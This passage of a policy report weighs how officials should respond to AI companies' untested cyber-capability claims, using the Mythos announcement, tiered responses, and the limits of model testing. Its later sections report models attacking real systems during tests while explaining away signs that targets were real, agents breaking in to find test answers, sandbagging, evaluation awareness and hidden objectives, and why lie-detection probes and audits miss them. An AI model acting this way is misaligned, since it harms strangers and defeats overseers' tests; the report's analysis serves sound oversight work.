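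An independent body then tests the model. The test detects the ability in 80% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. Of the 36 companies that made the announcement, about 7.2 with the ability and 1.35 without it would get a positive result. A positive result therefore raises the probability to 84%, and a negative one lowers it to 7%.

Let the preventable loss be 100. At a 25% probability, acting prevents an average loss of 25, so a measure that costs 5 is worth taking at once, and would still be worth taking after a negative test. A measure that costs 50 is not worth taking based on the announcement alone but would be after a positive test, so officials should wait for the result.

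The 30% is the hardest number to estimate. If companies without the ability made the claim only 10% of the time, the announcement would raise the probability to 50%. If they made it as often as companies with the ability, the probability would stay at 10%.

### What a fast test is worth

Waiting for a test is also risky, because attackers may act in the meantime. Suppose that each week of waiting makes another 5 of the 100 impossible to prevent. The table compares acting at once with waiting a week for the result and then acting only if acting is worthwhile.

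| Cost of the measure | Average net benefit of acting at once | Average net benefit of waiting a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 14.3 |
| 50 | −25 | 7.1 |

The middle row shows a weakness in the simple rule. A measure that costs 20 passes the rule at 25%, but officials do better by waiting, because they will probably learn from the test that the claim is false and avoid spending the 20. With a one-week test, only measures that cost less than about 8 are worth taking immediately.

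If the test took eight weeks, 40 of the 100 could no longer be saved by the time the result arrived. Waiting for the result before deciding on the measure that costs 50 would then be worth almost nothing. Officials would have reason to take measures costing up to about 17 without any test, so slow testing leads them to act more often on the company's word alone.

AISI could publish its evaluation of Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement because it already had the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote that the evaluation supported a position between hype and dismissal, which seems right. AISI confirmed that the model could attack weakly defended networks but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. The result therefore gave a small firm with poor security more reason to spend money than it gave a large bank.

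### Why responses should come in tiers

Officials can usually take steps that require little money or effort immediately and save the more demanding ones until the evidence improves.

| Kind of step | When to take it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off even if the claim is false | At once | Installing security updates, restricting access, keeping logs |
| Pays off only if the claim is probably true | After an independent test supports it | Much shorter deadlines for patching, large spending on rebuilding systems from nothing |
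| Does serious harm if the claim is false | When strong evidence points to an attack soon | Taking services offline, ordering a model off the market |

The top row lists the no-regret measures, which made up much of what supervisors asked of banks in the spring. AISI ended its evaluation by recommending the same kind of basics, pointing readers to Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that protects against common attacks "whether those threats are AI assisted or not".

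A measure can be cheap and a good bet but still waste money if the claim is false, like the one that costs 5 in the worked example. A no-regret measure is useful whether or not the claim is true, such as a bank's repair of a flaw that criminals already know how to use. The difference matters when companies make many such announcements, because small wasted sums add up.

Tiers work best if officials decide in advance what evidence would move them from one to the next. Otherwise they will have to decide under pressure, while the company and its rivals lobby them. The Commerce Department had no agreed test when it issued the June directive against Anthropic's newest models. That directive belongs in the bottom row, though it might have satisfied the decision rule if officials had good unpublished evidence that an attack was close.

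### The case that officials overreacted

On May 20, about six weeks after the announcement, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that early fears that the model would dramatically increase hacking were "looking overstated" and that security professionals had been much calmer than governments. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to real attacks.

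Someone with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than researchers could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was confirming bugs and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official now at the security company Halcyon, said that criminals were already completing ransomware attacks in under an hour and that most threats did not involve AI. People Reuters interviewed also argued that the model needed so much computing power and supporting software that few people could have used it well.

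These arguments mostly concern how much harm Mythos would add and what would prevent it. They don't show that the model lacked the ability Anthropic described. If fixing bugs is the bottleneck, a tool that finds more of them makes the problem worse, so pressing banks to patch faster was sensible. Kaiser's argument also supports the no-regret measures, since a bank that can stop a one-hour attack by people is better prepared for an attack by a machine.

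The lack of attacks by May 20 is weak evidence too. Only Anthropic's chosen partners and a few testers had the model, so outsiders could not have used it for crime unless somebody leaked or stole it. Reuters also reported evidence of danger. The same early user said Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt than older models needed, which lowers the skill an attacker requires. On May 11 Google announced that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a mass scale.

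Sceptics had a better comparison in GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many tests. OpenAI released it to the public in April, and no cyber catastrophe followed. Epoch AI replied that people who thought the two models were equal had often relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests too easy to show a difference. It still expected wide release of Mythos-level abilities to force software makers to patch much faster.

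#### Newport's advice

In mid-April, the computer scientist Cal Newport went further in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, advising readers to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone had independently verified them. He pointed out that Anthropic had credited the earlier Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 zero-days, and that Mythos had scored 83.1% on one well-known benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6. To him, this looked like solid incremental progress.

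Some of Newport's evidence is weaker than it looks. A rise from 66.6% to 83.1% also means the model failed about half as often. Newport listed a statement by the head of Hugging Face and Stanislav Fort's experiment with small models as separate findings, but a reader commented that both referred to the same experiment. Fort also gave the models the flawed code. Newport did not discuss the tests AISI published on April 13, or the gap between 2 and 181 working Firefox exploits, which was the strongest sign of a large jump in Anthropic's account.

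The advice is better than the evidence Newport gave for it. In the worked example, an official who ignored the announcement would still put the probability at 10%, which is enough to justify the measure that costs 5. A positive test would then raise the probability to 64%, enough to justify the measure that costs 50. The official would therefore take the same measures as one who gave the announcement some weight, except for any measure that cost between 10 and 25 and could not wait for the test.

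Newport's advice therefore does little harm when a trusted tester reports quickly. But when nobody can test a claim for months, following the advice would mean treating a company's warning as worthless even if the company had strong reasons to be honest.

### The case that they were right, or late

The strongest argument for acting early is that the models were improving faster than the testers had expected. AISI measures this with a time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

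The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and nearly sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. If the faster rate held, an official who had planned for the slower one and taken a year to write new rules would find that models could handle tasks about twice as long as expected.

AISI cautioned that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and that it had timed few people on them. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so its results understate what the models can do. It could not tell whether the two new models marked a faster trend or a single jump. But leaving out any one model moves the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which involved ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber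 capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

These results are directly relevant to the April claim because Mythos Preview was one of the two models that beat the trend. They also suggest that governments were late. AISI had an internal estimate of very fast growth two months before the announcement but published it only in May. Logan Graham of Anthropic also expected rapid progress, saying that "within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb" beside newer models, as quoted in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

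Waiting also becomes more dangerous once anyone can download a comparable model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested by June, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. With the same lag, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. It could easily take longer, because GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jump in April. Even so, officials waiting for certainty could not count on more than a few months in which Anthropic controlled who had such a tool.

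#### Break-ins during tests

Starting in July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. After OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic announced three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth, from January.

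In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an application before it stopped, BTW Media reported.

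Most of these incidents, though alarming, are weak evidence about the April claim. That claim was about finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them, whereas Anthropic reported that the attacks in the three July cases used basic weaknesses and no zero-days. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a model that could rarely write a working exploit. So break-ins of this kind would probably have happened even if Mythos Preview were less capable than Anthropic said. The Hugging Face attack did involve a zero-day, but the models were OpenAI's.

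The break-ins do bear on a danger that the April announcement hardly mentioned, that a model may attack real systems without being asked. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that the targets were real. In its July test of Mythos 5, AISI gave the model internet access deliberately, not through a configuration mistake, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub.

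They also show that testing can cause harm. The rule assumed that delay was the only downside of testing, but a tester who rushes and leaves a connection open may end up attacking strangers with the model being tested.

#### The PHP flaws

In October, AI-assisted audits exposed two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The security firm Calif found the first in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a team at Google-owned Wiz independently found both with help from the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. PHP released its fixes on October 21. By then the EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies had advised organizations to take systems offline.

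*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had noticed several of the PHP bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Calif contributed a working attack, which fits the better-supported part of Anthropic's April claim, that AI had become much better at turning flaws into exploits.

But Mythos was not involved. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. The flaws support the general warning that AI would expose serious vulnerabilities in widely shared software, but they are not evidence that Mythos was exceptional. They are also some evidence against the idea that restricting one model would gain much time, since a publicly available model was finding critical flaws four months later.

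The mass attacks that many people expected had not arrived by October 26. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security researchers had seen attempts since October 17, four days before the fixes. By the morning of October 26, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report that day of a successful attack on a real organization. The confirmed successes were 35 intrusions into decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack.

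People disagree about why. Whittaker credits the months of secret coordination that got fixes to the largest web hosts before attackers knew the details. Troy Hunt (2026), who runs the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, doubts in *Weekly Update 527* that precautions explain the outcome. He argues that huge numbers of neglected websites took none, and that attackers would have broken into them if the flaws had been easy to exploit.

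Hunt's argument is good because the neglected sites work as a rough control group. It is not quite conclusive, since many abandoned sites sit on servers run by large hosting companies, which may have installed the fix without the owners doing anything. Whittaker agrees with Hunt that the flaws were hard to exploit and wrote, "We got lucky." They may not stay hard to exploit, because the security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased attack that works against ordinary configurations.

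None of this can justify what officials did in April, because it had not happened yet. Their actions should be judged by what they knew then. By that standard, meetings and advice about basic security easily met the decision rule, even for someone who gave Anthropic's word no weight. Official statements that presented Anthropic's claims as established fact are harder to defend, because they made the evidence look stronger than it was and would damage the authorities' credibility somewhat if the claims proved wrong.

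### Whether repeated alarms reduce trust

An official who follows the decision rule will raise many false alarms. In the worked example, 27 of the 36 announcements are false, so an official who took the cheap measure after each one would be responding to a false announcement three times out of four. Taking it each time would still be the right decision, but the rule doesn't account for the harm done if repeated false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

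The best evidence on this comes from weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected. The most natural explanation is that people ignored warnings, though the study did not observe them doing so.

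Other research found that false alarms had less effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), studied people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice.

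It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Warnings about AI are rarer than tornado warnings, and their outcomes are harder to judge, whereas people can see the next day whether a tornado came. On December 3, six weeks after the fixes, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the PHP response had been an overreaction. People who think it was will trust the next warning less, even if the precautions worked.

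Some observers think repeated alarms have already begun to do damage. *Black October*, a post on the security blog Between The Hacks, argued that when every flaw is an emergency "the word *emergency* stops helping", because people can no longer use it to decide what to fix first. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, complained that people had been predicting cyber catastrophe in the same terms for thirty years, and that news media treated the worry of serious people as evidence in itself. Constellation Research, in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, asked whether Anthropic's July disclosure was "Real worry or marketing?", even though the company was admitting to an embarrassing failure. These are two opinions and a headline, and none measures whether officials or banks now respond less to warnings.

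Tiers can limit public false alarms. If authorities quietly took steps that require little effort after an announcement and issued public warnings only after a positive test, 16% of their warnings in the worked example would be false instead of 75%, but they would fail to warn about one true claim in five. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that authorities could also improve warnings by stating a probability, which the financial authorities' papers on Mythos did not do.

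#### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages, and the United States had no reliable way to count them. In 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 in service within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

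Photographs from the first spy satellites showed that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles. In September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, and the true figure may have been as low as four. By then, fear of a Soviet lead had helped build political support for a large expansion of the American missile force, which was much harder to reverse than a warning would have been.

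Khrushchev's boasts resemble an untested capability claim because he gained from being believed and his listeners could not check what he said. The satellites provided an independent test, but only about three years after the worst estimates. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that for much of the 1960s official American forecasts had underestimated future Soviet missile numbers. Analysts may have overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap, though they may also have assumed that the Soviet Union would stop building once it had caught up.

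## Who is able to test a model and what the tests can miss

The United States used its own satellites to settle the dispute over whether there was a missile gap with the Soviet Union. No public body can check a claim about an AI model as easily, because the developer holds the model and usually decides who may test it. Verification capacity is the staff, access, computing power and legal authority a body needs to check a claim itself. Each likely tester is short of at least one of these.

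| Body | Staff and money | How it gets an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | By agreement with the developer |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year | By agreement with the developer |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists | By legal demand, since August 2026 |
| Financial supervisors | Often short of AI specialists | Rarely gets one, since its powers cover banks and not AI developers |
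| METR and other private evaluators | Mostly small teams | By invitation |

### The government testers

AISI has priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, as well as the staff and budget in the table. That computing power is most useful for studying open models, because closed ones normally run on the developer's own machines. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its annual budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). AISI's first report on trends in AI drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

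CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget. It had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This count is hard to compare with AISI's 30 models, because a tester can evaluate one model several times. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

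In April the administration hired a director for the center and fired that person within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST has filled in since. The administration has also renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

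Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration also planned to move three senior officials there. Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. Outsiders have little to judge by because the center has stopped publishing its reports on particular models.

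Congress has not decided how much money CAISI needs. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. For comparison, Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, ten times CAISI's annual budget.

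The European Commission's AI Office has the most legal power to demand access to a model. Since August 2 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But it has much less testing experience than AISI, and the Commission does not plan to set up its own capacity for cyber evaluations until 2027. For now, the AI Office would probably learn less from testing a model than AISI would.

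### What the Cambridge survey found about financial supervisors

Three weeks after the Mythos announcement, the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance published *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The report draws on a survey of financial firms, AI vendors and 130 public authorities, including central banks and financial regulators, carried out between October 2025 and January 2026. Two in ten authorities described their own use of AI as advanced, compared with four in ten financial firms.

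Of about 120 authorities that answered a question about data collection, 24% collected data on how firms use AI, and 43% had no plan to start within two years. Only 13% collected data on AI-related cyber risks and defenses, which the authorities would soon have to question banks about.

Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) used the survey results to question whether authorities could deal with models like Mythos. The survey supports that doubt only indirectly, because its questions covered AI use and data collection, not model testing. A central bank may use AI to sort complaints without having anyone who could run a cyber range, or may have a few good testers while hardly using AI.

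The survey's overall results also depend on the mix of respondents. About 61% of the authorities were in emerging and developing economies, where 10% reported advanced use of AI, compared with 33% in advanced economies. Only two of the 130 operated in North America, so the survey provides very little evidence about the officials who called in the American banks on April 7. Participation was voluntary and the authorities rated themselves. If those interested in AI were more likely to reply, the true shares are lower than reported.

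The authorities seem to know that they lack capacity. When the researchers asked about priorities for overseeing AI, 79% chose investing in supervisory tools, skills and test environments, which tied with clearer guidance for first. One good evaluation can serve many supervisors, so they don't all need their own testers, but each needs somebody who can read an evaluation well enough to notice, for example, that seven of ten attempts failed.

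### What each level of access can settle

Testers can have anything from an ordinary subscription to a company's internal files.

| What the tester has | Claims it can settle | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Whether the product can do a task, and about how often | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | What the model could do for somebody who got around them | Why the model behaves as it does |
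| The model's internal calculations | Some claims about whether it is hiding what it knows | What happened in the company's own use of it |
| Company records | How many attempts a result took, or when staff noticed an escape | Anything the company did not record |

A tester with access to Mythos Preview and the same Firefox flaws could measure how often the model writes a working exploit, but would need Anthropic's records to find out how many attempts it took to produce the original 181 working exploits.

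Having a model's records does not make up for lacking access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. From the transcripts, they could work out what the agents had done. But they could not query the main model involved, so they could not test what it would do if they changed the task or the instructions. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public.

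A 2025 experiment suggests that deeper access helps testers find hidden problems. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal it would not disclose, then asked four teams to find out what was odd about it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find it. Because only one team had this limited access, skill or luck could explain part of the difference.

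### An experiment with simulated auditors

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this access helps, and whether more data or computing power could replace it. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to answer a question about another model. They varied what each probe could see of the model, how many of the model's responses it could use, and how large the probe was, and scored every combination.

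At the lowest level of access, a probe could use only the model's answer. The next level added the model's confidence scores. Higher levels added its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between the input and the answer), starting with the one nearest the answer.

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models for this. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. For all but the smaller probes, using 100 responses instead of 4 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. This is to be expected, because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers, which an auditor can estimate by collecting enough answers.

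A different task tested whether an auditor could catch a dishonest developer. The auditor sent a model an input, and the developer could secretly return the model's response to some other input. The score was the chance that the probe rated a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however much data they had. Access to the confidence number raised the score by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the answer by 0.06, and the one nearest the input by 0.05. With full access the average was therefore only about 0.69, though the better combinations scored well above that.

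For the last task, the probes had to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. They were trained on model replies, some of which followed an instruction to deceive. Goyal and colleagues used the same kind of score and found that a probe with one hidden layer trained on 100 examples reached 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a probe with no hidden layers trained on 3,000. A probe with one hidden layer trained on 3,000 examples reached 0.98. Deeper layers added almost nothing, except on one model, Mistral.

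These lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model lied by choosing an answer it would not have given under neutral conditions, two of the models' probes did no better than chance. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse. The probes may have learned to spot traces of the instruction to deceive, which a model that lies for its own reasons would not have received.

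The results support the view that a law should not specify access alone. A company that refuses to share hidden layers could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but that offer would be nearly useless to an auditor who suspected the company of swapping the answers. The exact scores deserve less weight because the models in two of the tasks were tiny and the main charts show the best of 64 runs, picked using the same data that produced the scores. Picking runs this way makes the probes look better than they would in practice.

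None of the three tasks concerns what a model can do. The paper also uses "compute" to mean the size of the auditor's probe, whereas the important number in a cyber evaluation is how much computing the tested model gets. For a claim like Anthropic's in April, a tester who can send enough queries to a version without safeguards has most of the necessary access. The harder part is making sure the test measures what it should.

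### How a test can give the wrong answer

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing power. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. For example, Google DeepMind researchers reported in early 2024 that their models solved 29% of InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at about high-school level. Another group later reached 72%. Rustem Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, then reached 95% with ordinary tools, simple prompts and several attempts per puzzle (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024). Newer models account for some of the rise, but an official who read only the first result could have badly underestimated what existing models could do.

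A tester can mistake a refusal for an inability. If a model declines to write an exploit, the tester learns about its safeguards but not whether it could write one. CAISI therefore asks for versions without safeguards, though results from those versions don't show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

The developer knows its model best and may be better than any outsider at eliciting its full capabilities, but it also has an interest in the result. An outside tester can elicit more by asking the developer for its best prompts and tools and then trying to improve on them, though a 30-day review may not allow enough time for this.

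#### Too little computing power

A low limit on tokens can hide part of a model's ability, as it would have for Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Too few attempts can also hide it. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

A sensible budget for a test therefore depends on who might misuse the model. A limit that would be generous for a teenager could be far too low for a foreign intelligence service. Testers can publish results at several budgets so that readers can see whether the score has leveled off.

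#### Questions the model has seen before

Most errors of this kind make a model look stronger than it is. Models train on text from the internet, which can include test questions and their answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, wrote roughly a thousand new problems to match a popular set of grade-school arithmetic questions. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little difference.

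The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. In October 2026 Scale released the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, a set of 600 chemistry questions about knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half of the questions correctly. The best answered about 67%. Max Fenkell of Scale said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Fenkell has a commercial interest in this claim, but the arithmetic study supports it.

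In July, NIST introduced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Such data is hard to keep secret because testers of a closed model normally have to send the questions to the developer's computers. The questions stay secret only if the developer agrees not to keep them or train on them.

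A model can also find the answers during the test, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they broke into Hugging Face. A high score obtained that way would be poor evidence of the skill being tested, although the break-in itself was fairly strong evidence of hacking ability.

#### Tests that are unlike the real task

The undefended networks in AISI's tests were easier to attack than a well-run bank's. Other tests may be harder than real life, for example if the model lacks tools that a criminal would have. It isn't always obvious in advance whether a test will overstate or understate what a model can do.

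The gap between a test result and a claim can be especially wide when the claim is about people using a model. Testers use "uplift" to mean how much a model helps someone beyond what they could already do. A test like Scale's measures the model's answers, but a correct answer gives no uplift to a person who cannot carry it out or who could have found it in a library.

Measuring uplift properly requires human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, about half with language models and half with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the first group completed the core series, as did five of the 76 in the second. These results show no sign of uplift, but with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The model users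 also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models tested are now well over a year old.

Trials like this take months, so they usually describe models that their makers have already replaced. NIST is at least trying to standardize the methods. On November 24 it asked for public comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.)

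#### Testing a different version

Evaluators often receive a model weeks before its release, while the developer is still changing it, so a test can understate what the released model can do, as AISI's April report on Mythos Preview did. Tests can also overstate it. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation to LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people vote between pairs of answers. That version ranked second, but the version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

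Meta had labeled its entry "experimental", so an attentive reader could have noticed that it might differ from the released model, but most evaluations include no such clue. Testers could publish the version's exact name and date and, if the developer agrees, a cryptographic hash of its weights. Someone would still need access to the company's systems to confirm that customers are getting the same model.

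After a test, a developer can add tools, raise computing limits or change safeguards without changing the model. Each of these changes can affect what users can do with the product.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A model that fails a task ten times out of ten may still be able to do it. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^10, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. So at 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. An attacker using a model that succeeds 26% of the time would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts.

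More attempts narrow the range but cost more. The table uses the BIS estimate of the cost of a full attempt with Mythos Preview and AISI's much lower estimate for earlier Anthropic models.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible | Cost at the BIS estimate | Cost at AISI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $50,000 to $100,000 | $850 |
| 30 | 10% | $150,000 to $300,000 | $2,550 |
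| 100 | 3% | $500,000 to $1 million | $8,500 |
| 299 | 1% | $1.5 million to $3 million | About $25,000 |

If the BIS is right about the price and CAISI had to pay it, ruling out a 1% success rate on a single task would take 15% to 30% of the center's annual budget. At AISI's price, even a small tester could afford it, so the disagreement over cost matters to testers as well as to supervisors worried about criminals.

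The calculation also assumes that the ten attempts were a fair sample of what the model can do. Repeating a test does not correct for weak elicitation, so if the tester used a poor prompt, even 299 failures would show only that the model rarely succeeds with that prompt.

A model's success on a test is much stronger evidence than its failure. If a model breaks into a simulated network once, and the tester has checked that it did not find the solution somewhere, then the model can do so under those conditions. Officials should therefore be quicker to believe a test that found a dangerous ability than one that did not. A company that reports failing to elicit such an ability should be ready to show how hard it tried.

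### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It was already common in 2025. That year, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, by Joe Needham and colleagues, tested how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

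A model may consider that it is in a test without believing it, and even a model that believes it may behave as it would elsewhere. The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If the thought is nearly as common there, it can't explain much of any difference in behavior between the two settings. If the model almost never has it there, good behavior in the test is poor evidence of how the model behaves with customers.

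A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behavior than for tests of ability. A model that recognizes a test may act more honestly or cautiously than it otherwise would, but recognizing the test cannot give it a skill it lacks. If it writes a working exploit, for example, it has shown that it can write one, even if it recognized the test.

A test can underestimate a model's ability if the model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported an example in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of a set of multiplication problems right when it had reason to do well. Its accuracy fell to 34% when documents in the test implied that a high score would lead the developers to remove its skill at arithmetic.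 The researchers designed the test to see whether sandbagging could happen, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary evaluations.

Sandbagging would be hard to spot from a single score, because deliberate failure and real failure can look the same. A tester can compare the score with the model's performance on related tasks, or with earlier versions, and ask about any unexplained drop. Access to the model's internal calculations may also help, but Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lies, so finding no sign of lying would not prove that the model had tried its best. Records of the model's everyday use may be the best check. If a model does something in everyday use that it failed to do in the test, the test underestimated its ability, though usually only the developer could notice this.

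## Independent auditors and laws that require disclosure

A developer usually holds the best evidence about its own model and may have good reason not to publish that evidence. In April, for instance, Anthropic could not describe an unpatched flaw without helping attackers. Cryptography partly solves this problem by letting a company prove that it had a document on a certain date without showing it to anyone.

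### Proving that a report exists without showing it

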